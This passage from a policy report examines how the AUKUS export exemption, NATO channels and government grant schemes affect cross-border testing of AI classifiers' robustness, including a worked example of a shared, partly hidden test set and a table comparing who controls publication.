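- The item must not be on a list of excluded technologies.
- The transfer must stay within the three countries.
- Classified material still requires clearances and secure facilities.

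The exemption doesn't cover other allies. Canada has its own, older one, while New Zealand, Germany and France generally need licences. An Australian laboratory that receives a classifier under the exemption can't pass it to a colleague in Berlin.

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have already tested AI together. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, they used drones and ground vehicles to jointly detect military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained some during flight. Later that year, a trial in South Australia tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack. The governments called the trials successful but published little about accuracy, so outsiders can't compare the models with one another or with an unmodified baseline.

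NATO offers broader but looser channels. Experts from member countries form research groups on agreed subjects through its Science and Technology Organization, and each country normally pays for its own people. Some reports are public, but even those marked "NATO Unclassified" are for official use and need approval before release. NATO's accelerator, DIANA, gives start-ups small grants and access to test sites. Australia isn't a NATO member but can join some activities as a partner.

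Permission to share data doesn't guarantee access to the model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until the American government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes this to a Politico report based on anonymous sources, and AISI confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By mid-October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) had already reported in April that Britain would cooperate with France, Germany and Canada, but those countries can't supply the leading American models.

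### A shared test set

Suppose a British university, an American company and an Australian government laboratory want to know how well vehicle classifiers resist painted patches. They agree to build one shared test set so that results from the three countries can be compared.

The partners start with 10,000 public photographs. The university labels them, the company designs patches to fool the classifiers, and the laboratory writes the scoring code. All three countries' export rules exempt published information and some kinds of basic or fundamental research, so the partners probably need no licence as long as they are free to publish. They still have to settle more ordinary questions, such as who owns the photographs and whether people's faces are visible. They should also agree that the company can't block a ranking that places its own model last.

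If the partners publish every picture, developers can train on them and score highly without making their classifiers more robust. The partners could instead publish 8,000 and leave 2,000 with the Australian laboratory, which would run other people's classifiers on them, much as NIST did in the TrojAI programme. A company that won't send its model abroad could promise not to keep the hidden pictures and let the laboratory submit them to its server.

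The partners then want to use pictures from military drones, and each country has 300. If a classifier gets 55% right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way on 300 pictures and about 3 on 900. By pooling their pictures, three countries can therefore detect a 5-point improvement that one country might mistake for luck, provided that the pictures aren't near-identical frames from the same video.

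Moving the pictures is much harder at this stage. The university has to become an authorised user, and a Canadian or Indian researcher on its team may need separate permission. Someone also has to check the list of excluded technologies. A drone classifier may not be exempt, since an older list for defence trade with Britain and Australia excluded target recognition for groups of autonomous vehicles. If American technical data goes into the shared file, American rules still apply to it in Adelaide, so each country's pictures should stay in a separate folder with its own markings.

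The partners can get most of the benefit more simply by sending the same scoring code to each country, which runs it on its own pictures and shares only the number of correct answers. If the classifier gets 210, 165 and 120 right, the combined score is 495 out of 900, or 55%, the same as they would have got from one pooled file.

They cannot see why the classifier did so badly on the last 300 pictures, and the scores may be secret if the classifier is in service. But a number is easier to protect than a folder of drone footage, and all three countries can use the university's open code to do the counting. If a score looks alarming, the governments can arrange for a few people with security clearance to examine those pictures together.

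The AUKUS exemption lets the partners exchange the military data but doesn't let them publish anything. Australia, Britain and the United States must each approve the release of results from their own footage, so one reluctant government could hold up the joint paper. The partners should agree at the start that each country can withdraw its own figures but not stop the others from publishing theirs. They also need a minimum number of countries for a combined score, because if two countries publish their results and the total is public, anyone can work out the third country's result by subtraction.

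### Who decides what is published

The schemes differ more on publication than on money:

| Scheme | Who pays | Who controls publication | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR | Government, with companies invited to add money | Unclear; the partners' agreements aren't public | Talks, subjects and a programme for small firms |
| Innovate UK defence theme | Government and companies | Mainly the consortium, which has to protect its intellectual property | Project descriptions; no results yet |
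| Alignment Project, DSIT grants | Government | Mainly the researchers; the government may also publish | A list of projects; most are still under way |
| European Defence Fund research | EU | The consortium, within secrecy rules | Mostly summaries; governments get a confidential report |
| Confiance.ai | State and industry | The members | Methods and software tools |
| AUKUS trials | Each government pays its own costs | Every government whose information is involved | Announcements with few measurements |

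DSIT's agreement gives the government a licence to publish the material, so a university that lost interest or came under pressure from a company couldn't prevent its publication. The other partnerships don't advertise this useful protection. A defence ministry could use the same clause for general methods and exclude results on equipment in service.

A consortium that owns its results can usually publish them, but may prefer not to. Innovate UK asks universities how they will spread their findings, but a paper that reveals how a detector works may weaken the protection that applicants had to promise in the same application. Customers need a common test to compare products, so the partners could release the test set and keep the detector private.

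The most useful missing figures on AUKUS would be how many research projects have used the exemption, how long universities wait to become authorised users, and how often a transfer fails because the technology is excluded. Without them, nobody outside the three governments can tell whether the exemption has helped small robustness projects or mainly the large manufacturers that already had export lawyers.
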